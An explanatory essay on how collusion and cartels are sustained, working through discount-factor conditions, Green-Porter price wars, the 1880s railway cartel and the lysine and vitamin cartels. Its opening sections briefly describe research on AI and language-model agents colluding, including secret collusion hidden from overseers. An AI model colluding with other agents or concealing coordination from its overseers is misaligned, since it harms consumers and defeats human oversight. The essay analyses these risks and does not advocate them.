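# How cooperation sustains collusion, cartels and criminal organisations, and what this means for AI agents

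## How rivals keep a bargain that no court will enforce

Collusion is cooperation that harms others, among parties who are supposed to act independently. Manufacturers collude when they fix a price together, and building contractors do so when they decide among themselves who will win a tender. A cartel is a group of competing sellers who jointly fix prices, output, customers or bids. Criminal organisations make similar arrangements over territory and trade. Economists and computer scientists have recently begun to study collusion by software, because programs that set prices, and AI agents built on language models, can cooperate where the public expected them to compete.

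Parties to a collusive agreement have to enforce it themselves, because the law either forbids it or refuses to recognise it. A cartel member cannot sue another for selling below the agreed price, as a builder could sue a supplier who broke a contract. Colluding parties mostly rely on the same means that sustain harmless cooperation: they deal with one another repeatedly, watch one another, and retaliate against anyone who breaks the agreement.

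### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two brickworks serve the same town. Builders buy 100 loads a week, a load costs 4 to make, and each brickworks can charge 10 or 8 per load. If both charge the same price, each sells 50 loads. If only one charges 8, it sells 90 loads and its rival sells the other 10.

| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charges 10 | A earns 300, B earns 300; builders pay 1,000 | A earns 60, B earns 360; builders pay 820 |
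| A charges 8 | A earns 360, B earns 60; builders pay 820 | A earns 200, B earns 200; builders pay 800 |

A brickworks earns more by charging 8 than by charging 10, whatever its rival does. If the rival charges 10, the brickworks earns 360 instead of 300, and if the rival charges 8, it earns 200 instead of 60. So both charge 8 and earn 200 each, although each would earn 300 if both charged 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing but end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In this example 8 is the competitive price, meaning that no seller can gain by changing only its own price when only the present round counts (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). Any higher price is called supracompetitive.

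Textbooks tend to present the dilemma as a misfortune, and for the two players it is. But the usual table leaves out the builders, who pay 800 a week when the brickworks compete and 1,000 when they cooperate. Everything the sellers gain by cooperating comes from the builders. The dilemma therefore protects the builders, and much of competition policy consists of keeping sellers in it.

### What counts as collusion

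If the two managers meet for lunch and settle on 10, their collusion is explicit because they arranged it by communicating. Suppose instead that one of them posts a price of 10 on Monday, the other follows on Tuesday, and neither cuts the price afterwards because each expects the other to cut in reply. This is tacit collusion, which sellers sustain only by watching and responding to one another's moves. The builders pay the same either way. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that tacit collusion need not involve any collusion in the legal sense. Economists call it collusion because the resulting prices may look like a cartel's.

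Sellers may talk once at the start of an arrangement and never again. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) therefore separates the initiation of collusion from its implementation. Economists call an arrangement explicit if the sellers communicated at either stage. According to the paper, lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement" if the sellers talked only at the start, and "tacit coordination" if they never talked.

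Competition law generally punishes agreements, not parallel conduct alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Two brickworks that only follow each other's price lists have not made such an agreement, though courts have some freedom in deciding how little contact turns parallel pricing into one.

Researchers who study AI agents disagree about what "collusion" means. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses the term AI collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) has nearly the same wording. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, gives a similar but more exact definition, in which a coalition colludes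 when it coordinates to steer the group towards outcomes that conflict with the group's intended objective. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) instead defines collusion as a secret agreement that breaks the designer's rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense.

Green and colleagues take a hard case for both definitions from the economists Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield. Two petrol stations can each see the other's price and change their own instantly. A station that undercuts its rival wins hardly any customers, because the rival responds at once. Both stations may come to charge the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, without ever talking to each other.

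If collusion requires secrecy, the station owners have not colluded, because they have no agreement to hide and a regulator can see everything they do from the road. Yet drivers pay what a cartel would charge. Defining collusion as "unwanted cooperation" covers this case, but the definition must then specify who has to find the cooperation unwanted, since the owners want it. If one person's dislike were enough, drivers who joined together to boycott both stations would also be colluding. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in its course unit *Back-fire Risks* that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

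That seems right, so the behaviour alone cannot distinguish collusion from other cooperation. Parties collude when their cooperation harms someone else and a law, the rules of an auction or the designer of a system relies on them to decide separately. By that standard, the petrol stations collude tacitly, but the boycotting drivers do not collude, because nobody relies on drivers to choose their filling stations independently. Colluders often hide their cooperation because somebody would stop it, but American railways ran a cartel openly in the 1880s, when they had less to fear from the law.

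Defining collusion as secret cooperation is still useful where people supervise AI agents, because an overseer has a chance to stop open cooperation. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) focus on what they call "secret collusion", but the word "secret" would be redundant if all collusion were secret.

AI agents may strain the older concepts in other ways, several of which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists. It is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur when agents communicate in forms unlike human speech. And economists normally assume that each colluder has a selfish reason to compete, whereas AI agents may have complementary interests from the outset. This last difference matters for everything that follows, because the economics of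 cartels is about members who are tempted to cheat, and agents that all pursue one goal may have no reason to.

### Why a seller might not undercut

If the brickworks meet only once, they compete. If they meet every week, an undercut one week can reduce the undercutter's profits in later weeks. Each brickworks could follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. It charges the collusive price as long as everyone has always done so, and switches permanently to the competitive price after any deviation from the bargain, such as an undercut.

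C is a seller's profit per period while collusion lasts, D is its profit in the one period in which it undercuts the others, and N is its profit per period at the competitive price. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. If a period is a week and δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next week counts as 90 now, and 100 the week after counts as 81.

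A seller that stays in line earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns D once and N ever after:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Staying in line pays at least as well if C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).**

The top of the fraction is what a seller gains in the week it undercuts. The bottom is that gain plus C − N, the profit the seller loses in each later week. For the brickworks, the fraction is (360 − 300) / (360 − 200), or 0.375. Sellers can therefore hold the price at 10 without a contract if they value next week's profit at 37.5 per cent or more of this week's.

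Two conditions hide in this derivation, and Ivaldi and colleagues state both. The punishment must cost the deviating seller enough, and the others must find it in their own interest to carry the punishment out when the time comes. A return to the competitive price passes the second test automatically, because no seller can do better than charge that price while the others charge it. Harsher punishments exist. Sellers can push profits below the competitive level for a while, or aim at the offender alone: in a European case against Compagnie Maritime Belge, the allegation was that shipping lines chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of one targeted company. Measures like these hurt the punishers too, so they need some later reward for going through with them. (If sellers cannot tell a secret undercut from a slump in demand, price wars may break out although nobody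 has cheated.)

The argument also works only if there is no known last week. If both brickworks knew that week 50 was their last, neither would have any future cooperation to lose, so both would cut prices that week. Expecting this, they would have no cooperation to protect in week 49 either, so both would cut prices then too, and so on back to the first week.

The condition takes an especially simple form when n sellers offer one identical good at the same cost. Let the whole market yield a profit of π per period at the collusive price. Each seller's share is π/n. By shaving its price a little, one seller takes every customer and earns practically all of π. Competition afterwards drives the price down to cost and profit to zero. Putting C = π/n, D = π and N = 0 into the formula gives

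δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold discount factor is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four and 9/10 for ten. Ivaldi and colleagues note that with a discount factor of 0.6, two sellers could hold the monopoly price, while three would have to sell at cost. Adding sellers makes cheating more tempting because each has a smaller share of the market, and so has more customers to take from rivals and less to lose by taking them. When shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to cheat. A seller with a market share of s keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s, so one with a fifth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

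Interest alone seldom pushes δ below such thresholds. At an interest rate of R per period, the discount factor is 1/(1 + R), and four sellers of an identical good can collude as long as R stays under 33 per cent per period. No brickworks faces a weekly rate that high. If low interest rates were all that collusion required, most concentrated markets would be cartels, so most of the obstacles must lie in the conditions assumed in the formula.

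### Four sellers with numbers

Goods are rarely identical, so a seller who undercuts its rivals usually takes only part of the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests language models as price-setters in a market of this kind, and economists have run many related experiments in its two-seller version. In Lee's market, four sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to make. A product's attractiveness to buyers is x = exp((2 − price) / 0.25), and its share of the buyers is its x divided by 1 plus the sum of all four x's. The 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

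When all four sellers charge the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.0815 per period. When all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.2011. If three sellers stay at 2.05, a search over prices shows that the fourth's most profitable undercut is about 1.61, which raises its share from 19 to 59 per cent of all buyers.

| | All at the competitive price | All at the monopoly price | One seller undercuts |
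| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.61 against 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 | 0.355 for the undercutter, 0.103 for each of the others |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% | 12% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The critical discount factor is therefore

(0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56.

The threshold was 0.75 for four sellers of an identical good. Differentiation makes cheating less tempting, because the undercutter cannot capture the whole market, but it also makes the punishment milder, because the undercutter still earns some profit after collusion collapses. With these numbers, the weaker temptation has the larger effect. Two sellers in the same market would need only about 0.39, so collusion is still harder for larger groups to sustain in this model.

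A model makes collusion look easier to sustain if it doesn't let a seller choose its most profitable undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the grim-trigger condition to a model of two sellers, as a benchmark for experiments with language models, and lets a deviating seller switch only to the competitive price. With that restriction, a deviating seller in Lee's market would earn 0.268, and the threshold for sustaining collusion would drop to 0.36.

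When products differ, sellers too impatient to sustain a high collusive price can still sustain a lower one. If the four sellers aim for 1.60 instead of 2.05, each earns 0.143 and a seller that undercuts the others earns at most 0.164, so a discount factor of 0.26 is enough to sustain collusion.

The last row of the table shows consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Monopoly pricing reduces it by 0.66 per period, while the four sellers together gain 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is lost because some purchases no longer take place. This loss did not appear in the brickworks example because the builders' orders were fixed at 100 loads.

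Experimenters need a single measure of how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly. The collusion index is the share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers obtain:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In Lee's market, the denominator is 0.2011 − 0.0815 = 0.1196. Sellers who all charge 1.60 score (0.143 − 0.0815) / 0.1196, or 0.51. They get about half of the possible gain from little more than a third of the possible price rise, because the first increases above the competitive price drive few buyers away.

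The index can be low because prices are too high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most buyers would leave, each seller would earn 0.034, and the index would be −0.40. Someone looking only at profits would mistake this for fierce competition, even though the remaining buyers would be paying far more than a cartel would charge. Lee reports prices alongside the index because prices in some of the language-model markets did drift above the monopoly level.

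### What the folk theorem leaves open

The inequality for δ is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The version for pricing covers any division of profits that the market can yield and that leaves every seller with more than its competitive profit. If the sellers are patient enough and can see one another's prices, some set of strategies sustains that division, and no seller gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

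The theorem allows many outcomes. In Lee's market with a discount factor of 0.9, the sellers could hold a price of 2.05 or 1.60 forever, or settle on an arrangement that favours one of them. They could also charge 1.33 in every period, because competing forever is also an equilibrium. The theorem proves that patient sellers can collude, but not that they will or at what price. Ivaldi and colleagues write that theory "says little on how a particular industry will or will not coordinate" on collusion.

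Green and colleagues point out that folk theorems describe how a collusive arrangement runs but not how it starts. Many of the strategies in the proofs are so intricate that it is hard to believe sellers would arrive at the same one without talking. In 1984, Green and Porter analysed a cartel that needs no communication once it is under way, but they added in a footnote that it seemed natural to assume an explicit agreement at the start. Green and colleagues consider the petrol stations with their visible signs a rare exception, where sellers could begin colluding without talking. Experiments would have to show whether pricing programs make such exceptions more common, because the folk theorems are equally compatible with programs that find a collusive price and programs that never do.

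### Four tasks

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's central problem is secret price-cutting by its own members. Green and colleagues build on this, arguing that to deter such cheating, colluding firms need structures for setting prices, dividing the gains and enforcing the agreement. Enforcement involves both watching and punishing, and the group also faces threats from outside. Every collusive group, whether it sells bricks or stolen goods, therefore has to manage four tasks: agreeing on prices and how to divide the gains, watching for cheating, punishing it, and dealing with outside threats.

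Colluding sellers must first agree on a price and on how to divide the gain. Talking makes this easier. Without it, they depend on a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone, such as a round number or last year's market shares. Ivaldi and colleagues expect focal points to be harder to find as the group grows and its members become less alike, though they admit that economists have written little about this.

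The bargain also depends on monitoring, which is how members find out whether one of them has deviated. The threshold of 0.56 applies if the other three sellers notice an undercut after one period. If they need k periods, the undercutter collects D for k periods before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.56. The required discount factor rises to 0.75 with a delay of two periods, 0.87 with four and 0.94 with ten. A hidden discount can therefore break an arrangement that would easily survive an open one, because it takes longer to detect.

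The punishment for cheating must be severe enough to deter it, and the other members must be willing to carry it out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course treats the ability to punish as dual-use, because sanctions uphold ordinary social norms but can also serve extortion. Levenstein and Suslow, quoted by Green and colleagues, conclude from empirical work that cheating rarely destroys cartels, because the profits at stake give members a strong reason to find ways of limiting the temptation to cheat.

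The remaining problem is that a high price attracts new sellers, who are not party to the bargain and can undercut the group. Collusion can break down even before they arrive, as Ivaldi and colleagues explain, because a member who expects entry to wipe out the profits anyway has less to lose by cheating now. Suppose that in each period there is a 40 per cent chance that newcomers end the four sellers' collusion for good, whatever the four have done. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 then gives next period's collusive profit a weight of only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is below the 0.56 needed to sustain collusion, so the seller undercuts the others before any newcomer has appeared.

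## The American railway cartel of the 1880s

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast fixed their rates together through a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. Grain from the American Midwest passed through Chicago on its way to the east coast and Europe. The cartel also handled flour and provisions, but grain was by far its most important cargo. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) counts between three and five members at any one time from January 1880 to April 1886. The New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio ran the main lines.

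In a lecture on the cartel, Ellison (2022) explains why railways struggled under competition. Laying track from Chicago to New York was expensive, but running another train over it cost little, so rates that covered only the cost of running trains would never have repaid the cost of the track. The Baltimore and Ohio reached Chicago in 1874, and long rate wars followed. *Southern Railway and Steamship Association*, Henry Fink's 1905 account of the railway pools, attributes these wars to each company's efforts to win a larger share of the traffic during the depression after the panic of 1873.

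The committee set an official rate in cents per 100 pounds and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. Its organiser, Albert Fink, hired cheap labour to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The cars carried their owners' names, so the members knew how much each was shipping, and the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed the figures every week. But a railway could still promise a shipper a secret discount, which nobody could detect by counting cars.

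The trunk lines also tried to make discounts pointless. Under an 1877 agreement on westbound freight, a commissioner used waybills to work out what each company had carried, and companies that had carried more than their percentage had to hand the excess to those that had carried less. The agreement also covered eastbound freight from 1882. In a new contract in 1885, the stated purpose of dividing traffic was to remove the motive for violating the agreed rates "openly or secretly". Some later cartels largely replaced price wars with this kind of bookkeeping, but the railways continued to have price wars.

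They could do this openly because no federal statute yet forbade it. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, notes that many such agreements were unenforceable before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and illegal afterwards. In 1887, the Interstate Commerce Act had already forced the trunk lines to remove the division of traffic from their contract.

### A lost customer proves nothing

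When a cartel member loses business, it may not know whether a rival gave secret discounts or demand fell. Each member can therefore cheat and blame weak demand, and Stigler expected many cartels to collapse for that reason.

Edward Green and Robert Porter offered a different answer in 1984. In their model, sellers choose how much to produce and see only the resulting market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price drops below the trigger, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. They do this whatever caused the drop, so they don't need to find out who was to blame.

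A textbook version with two sellers shows how long the price war has to be. The sellers offer an identical good and together earn 100 per period at the monopoly price, or 50 each. With probability a, demand vanishes for a period and neither sells anything. Each seller sees its own sales but not its rival's price, so a seller without customers cannot tell a slump from an undercut. The two charge the monopoly price until one of them sells nothing, then charge cost for T periods, then return to the monopoly price. (Both know when a war is due, because a slump leaves both without sales and an undercutter knows what it has done.)

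Let V be the value to one seller of its present and future profits at the start of a high-price period, and W the value at the start of a war. A war brings no profit for T periods, after which high prices return, so W = δᵀV, where δ is the discount factor. In a high-price period there is demand with probability 1 − a, and another high-price period follows. Otherwise the seller earns nothing and a war follows:

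V = (1 − a)(50 + δV) + aδW.

Undercutting matters only if there is demand. The undercutter then earns 100 instead of 50, but faces a war instead of another high-price period. It gains 50 now and loses δ(V − W), so collusion holds if

δ(V − W) ≥ 50.

Replacing W with δᵀV in the equation for V gives

V = 50(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − a)δ − aδᵀ⁺¹).

With this value of V, the condition becomes δ(1 − δᵀ)(1 − a) ≥ 1 − (1 − a)δ − aδᵀ⁺¹, and collecting terms gives

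**2(1 − a)δ + (2a − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.**

If demand never vanishes and price wars last forever, this reduces to δ ≥ 1/2, the basic condition for two sellers of an identical good. The table assumes that demand vanishes in one period out of ten (a = 0.1) and that δ = 0.9.

| Length of war | Left-hand side of the condition | V if nobody cheats | Gain from undercutting | Loss from the war that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
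| No war | 0.900 | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 period | 0.972 | 413 | 50 | 37 |
| 2 periods | 1.037 | 384 | 50 | 66 |
| Forever | 1.620 | 237 | 50 | 213 |

A price war must last at least two periods to deter undercutting. Longer wars also deter it, but they reduce profit further, because every slump sets off a war. With two-period wars, the sellers average ten high-price periods before each war, the last of them a slump, so they spend a sixth of their time in price wars.

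The sellers fight even though neither has cheated and both can work this out. Undercutting does not pay under this arrangement, so when sales vanish, each seller can infer that low demand was the cause. But if they therefore chose not to fight, an undercut would also go unpunished, as in the table's first row, and each seller would gain 50 by cheating.

When demand is less reliable, price wars must last longer to deter cheating. If demand vanishes in 30 per cent of periods, a war must last four periods, and at 40 per cent it must last eight. Above about 44 per cent, no war is long enough, because slumps would soon end the high prices anyway and an honest seller would have too little to lose by cheating.

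### Two prices for the same journey

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined whether the railways' rate wars were punishments of this kind. He searched 328 weeks of official rates and grain tonnages for two patterns of pricing, one for periods of collusion and one for wars. Because rates and tonnages affect each other, he estimated a demand equation and a pricing equation together.

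To separate the two equations, he needed one variable that moved demand without directly changing how the railways priced, and another that moved rates without directly changing demand. For the first, he used ice on the Great Lakes. Boats carried grain more cheaply than trains but could not sail in winter, so the railways' traffic rose when the lakes froze. For the second, he used the switch between collusion and price war, which changes how much grain shippers send only by changing the rate.

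Press reports recorded when the cartel switched into and out of price wars, but Porter doubted their accuracy, so his preferred estimates treated the state of the cartel as unknown in every week. He estimated the two pricing rules, one a constant percentage above the other, that made the observed figures most likely, and the probability that each week belonged to either rule. He rejected a single pricing rule because it fitted the figures much worse.

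Ellison reports that rates averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds during collusion and 16 cents during price wars, which took up about 28 per cent of the weeks. With other factors held constant, collusion raised rates by about 72 per cent. In the first war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, which no change in the cost of running trains could plausibly explain. At average traffic of 25,384 tons a week, the 12-cent difference cost shippers about $61,000 a week. That figure overstates the harm if the railways were selling below cost during wars, as Ellison thinks they were when the rate fell to 12 cents.

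The pricing equation explained 86 per cent of the variation in rates when it used the inferred price wars, and 32 per cent when it used the press record instead. Some of this difference is automatic, because the procedure that infers the wars classifies weeks with low rates as wars. The procedure also has to assume that random errors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Ellison points out that without this assumption, it could not distinguish two pricing rules from one rule with errors that cluster around more than one value.

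Mariuzzo and Walsh used a Senate report of 1893 to count the weeks in which the cartel kept to the recommended rate, and found 251. Porter's method gives 246 weeks of collusion, and the press record only 203. Using the Senate's record also raises the explained variation from 32 to 67 per cent, even though no statistical procedure chose the weeks. This makes it unlikely that Porter's two regimes are a product of his statistics, although the Senate's record is not wholly independent evidence, since it also identifies price wars by looking at rates.

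### What started the wars

A cartel that kept collapsing and starting again would also produce two price levels. Green and Porter's theory predicts, more specifically, that price wars follow events that look like cheating. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) tested this by letting the chance of a price war depend on the state of the cartel in the previous week and on suspicious movements in traffic.

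Ellison also accounted for the tendency of strong weeks for grain to follow one another, which Porter had left out. Porter had estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the rate reduced traffic by only 0.8 per cent. This was puzzling, because a profit-maximising cartel would then have raised the rate further, earning more revenue while carrying less grain. With this change, Ellison estimated a reduction of 1.8 per cent, which implies that the railways charged close to the monopoly price when they colluded.

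His estimates also imply that price wars were long and continuous. A colluding cartel had about a 97 per cent chance of still colluding the next week, while one in a price war had only about a 7 per cent chance of returning to collusion, so the average war lasted about 14 weeks.

The evidence on what triggered price wars was much weaker. In the textbook example, a seller becomes suspicious when it loses customers. The railways could count one another's cars but could not see discounts, so they had reason to worry when more grain moved than the official rate could explain, or when one railway carried an unusually large share. Ellison found that both made a war more likely, though the estimates were only marginally significant. On these estimates, the effects were also far too small to deter cheating. A railway that gained 10 per cent of the market by cheating would have raised the chance of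 a war by only a few percentage points.

Perhaps Albert Fink reacted too cautiously and the members did cheat. Ellison found some signs of cheating, in periods when demand was suspiciously high for the official rate. Or Fink may have watched something the surviving figures only partly record, in which case the true trigger was stronger than the estimates suggest. It is hard to tell from between 8 and 11 price wars.

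### Booms that everyone could see

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed a rival theory in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). In their model, sellers can observe demand, and booms strain the cartel because a seller that undercuts the others captures an unusually large market, while the punishment costs it future profits, which depend on ordinary demand.

Suppose two sellers charging the monopoly price would each earn 50 in an ordinary period and 100 in a boom, when there are twice as many buyers. Half of all periods are booms, and the discount factor δ is 0.55. A seller that slightly undercuts the other roughly doubles its profit for that period. If punishment lasts forever, it then loses all later profits, which are worth 0.55/0.45 × 75, or about 92, today. That deters cheating in ordinary periods, when the gain is 50, but not in booms, when it is 100.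 The sellers can still collude if they lower their boom price until each earns about 79 in a boom. Average profit is then 64.3 per period, so future profits are worth 0.55/0.45 × 64.3, or about 79, which matches the gain from cheating. The agreed price is therefore lower in booms than in ordinary periods, even though neither seller is being punished.

Strictly speaking, this theory contains no price wars. The 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, adds a simpler version in which the cartel can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one, and the price drops sharply once demand passes a certain level. Rotemberg and Saloner claimed that the railways' price wars happened when demand was high, so they and Porter were citing the same cartel in support of different theories.

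Heavy traffic alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it may be a boom that every member recognises, as Rotemberg and Saloner assume, or an unexplained surge that makes members suspect a secret discount. Mariuzzo and Walsh used grain prices to separate foreseen from unforeseen changes in demand. A futures price shows what traders expected grain to cost in New York. If the actual price was higher, demand had risen unexpectedly.

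Mariuzzo and Walsh found that price wars tended to follow these surprises. A surprise of typical size (one standard deviation) raised the chance of instability in the next week by about 3 percentage points, and by about 15 in the long run. The predictable seasonal changes as the lakes opened and closed had no significant effect on when wars began, and neither did unusual shifts in the railways' market shares. They suggest that when a railway saw grain prices jump in New York but had not profited from the boom, it could not rule out that its partners had taken the business by cheating.

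Foreseeable changes in demand did affect rates while the cartel held together. For the same amount of traffic, the railways kept a larger margin over cost when demand was about to grow than when it was about to shrink. Economists would expect this, since members have less to lose by cheating when demand is about to fall. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, also found that the railways cut their rates in winter as the reopening of the lakes approached. Ellison's 1994 estimates showed no such seasonal effect, so the finding about foreseeable changes is less secure than the one about surprises.

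The evidence on what started the price wars favours Green and Porter over Rotemberg and Saloner, because unforeseen shocks mattered and foreseeable ones did not. But Rotemberg and Saloner's broader point, that a cartel must adjust its price when the temptation to cheat changes relative to future profits, may explain how the railways set prices between wars. There is much less support for the claim that the threat of war kept every member from cheating. The triggers Ellison found were too weak to do that, and Levenstein, drawing on earlier historical work, counts the trunk railways among the industries where members cheated in secret and collusion repeatedly broke down.

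It may never be possible to tell from rates and tonnages whether the railway cartel was punishing its members or collapsing and re-forming, because both can produce the same figures. Levenstein instead studied the letters and contracts of American and European bromine producers. Only two of their six price wars between 1885 and 1914 arose mainly from doubts about whether members were complying, and these lasted 12 weeks and 6 weeks. The other four were mainly fights over how to divide the profits, and the longest lasted 201 weeks.

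Debt may help explain why the railways' cartel broke down so often. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways with the express companies of the period, which were creditors and ran a cartel that never broke down. A heavily indebted company may need money too urgently to wait for the rewards of collusion, which in the model means it has a low discount factor. A comparison of two cartels cannot establish that debt made the difference, but this explanation would fit the signs of secret discounts that Ellison found.

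## The lysine and vitamin cartels, and the amnesty offered to those who confess

The trunk railways required members that carried more than their share of freight to compensate the others, but secret discounts and price wars continued. In the 1990s, the makers of lysine combined compensation with monthly sales reports, which worked much better for a while. Lysine is an amino acid that makes pigs and chickens grow faster. Manufacturers ferment it from sugar and sell it to feed companies, which choose almost entirely by price because one producer's lysine is as good as another's.

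Judge Kanne's opinion in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000) sets out the history of the lysine cartel. His court upheld the convictions of two executives of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company. Before 1991, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan and Miwon (later Sewon) of South Korea made all the world's lysine. They sometimes fixed prices, at up to $3.00 a pound. Then ADM opened the world's largest lysine plant, in Illinois, and a second Korean company, Cheil, entered the market. A price war followed, and the price fell to about 70 cents.

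### Quotas for lysine

ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko met in Mexico City in June 1992, partly to stay outside the reach of American antitrust law. They quickly agreed to raise the price of lysine to $1.05 by October and to as much as $1.20 by December, but they could not agree on how much each company would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market. Ajinomoto, the long-standing leader, did not think ADM deserved that much or could produce it.

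They raised the price anyway, and in the spring of 1993 it fell again. Executives later testified that without quotas each company had a reason to bid below the agreed price, and that the others then had to match the bid or lose the sale. ADM had shown Ajinomoto's managers and an engineer around its plant to prove its capacity. The deadlock lasted until October 1993, when Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto in California and threatened to flood the market unless ADM could sell more than in the previous year. Andreas accepted less than a third of the market in exchange for a large part of the market's future growth.

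The producers expected to sell 245,000 tons in 1994 and divided them as follows.

| Producer | Quota for 1994 (tons) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ajinomoto | 84,000 | 34% |
| ADM | 67,000 | 27% |
| Kyowa Hakko | 46,000 | 19% |
| Miwon | 34,000 | 14% |
| Cheil | 14,000 | 6% |

Cheil held out until March 1994, when the others offered it a quota of 17,000 tons. Each producer telephoned its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto, a manager at Ajinomoto. A producer that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs, to make up the difference.

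Compensation can turn a profitable price cut into a loss. Suppose that lysine costs 70 cents a pound to make, and that ADM cuts its price from $1.20 to $1.15 and sells 20,000 tons more than its quota as a result. It earns 45 cents on each extra pound, or $19.8 million, and gives up 5 cents a pound on its normal sales, or $7.4 million. Without compensation, it gains about $12.5 million. With compensation, it must also buy 20,000 tons from the others. If it pays the agreed price of $1.20, each pound costs it 50 cents more than making its own, or $22.0 million in total, and it ends the year $9.6 million worse off than if it had never cut its price. In general, a producer that cuts its price by d and exceeds its quota of Q by x units loses d(Q + x) with compensation, whatever lysine costs to make. Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly".

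The producers still had to trust one another to some extent, since a member could understate its sales or refuse to pay at the end of the year. But they now had to enforce only one settlement a year, which they could calculate from the sales reports, rather than deter every secret discount. By the end of 1994, each company had sold close to its quota.

Dividing the market remained the weak point. Sewon demanded a larger share for 1995, and at a meeting in Atlanta the others decided to leave Sewon out of the quotas. It still agreed to keep to the cartel's price.

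### The informant

The FBI learned of the cartel because of a false claim of sabotage at ADM. Mark Whitacre, who headed the ADM division that made lysine, was embezzling money from the company and eventually took at least $9 million. To cover this up, he claimed in 1992 that an Ajinomoto engineer had offered to name a saboteur inside ADM's plant for $10 million. ADM's Dwayne Andreas believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI.

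An agent then asked to tap Whitacre's home telephone to record the next demand. Whitacre knew no demand would come, so he confessed he had made up the story. To save himself, he agreed to help the FBI investigate price-fixing at ADM. Over two and a half years he made between 120 and 130 tapes, while the FBI secretly filmed the producers' meetings.

He was a poor informant who kept embezzling, lied to the FBI and told his gardener that he was a mole. There is no recording or FBI record of 80 of his 114 telephone calls to Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko. The defendants argued that someone so dishonest must have left out conversations that would have cleared them. Kanne rejected this because they had produced no evidence of such conversations, and because other people who had attended the meetings confirmed what was on the tapes.

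FBI raids in June 1995 ended the cartel. Ajinomoto began destroying documents in Tokyo, but Mimoto overlooked some that he kept at home and later handed them over. A jury convicted Andreas, Whitacre and Terrance Wilson, who had represented ADM at most of the meetings. Andreas and Wilson each received two years in prison, which the appeal court considered too short.

### Why the vitamin C cartel failed first

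Roche, a Swiss drug company, set up cartels in 16 vitamin products with 20 other manufacturers at the start of the 1990s. Six collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten ran smoothly until American prosecutors closed in on them in 1999. In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2022) used this difference to test whether cartels collapse when the condition for self-enforcing collusion is not met.

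The vitamin cartels also used quotas. Members froze their market shares at pre-cartel levels. Each autumn, the heads of their vitamin divisions forecast demand and converted the shares into tons, an exercise they called the "budget". Managers for each vitamin met every three months and compared the members' reported sales with government statistics on imports and exports. A company usually made a given vitamin at only one or two plants in its home country, so that country's exports showed roughly how much the company had shipped. Members could therefore check each other's reports, which the lysine producers could not do through their telephone calls.

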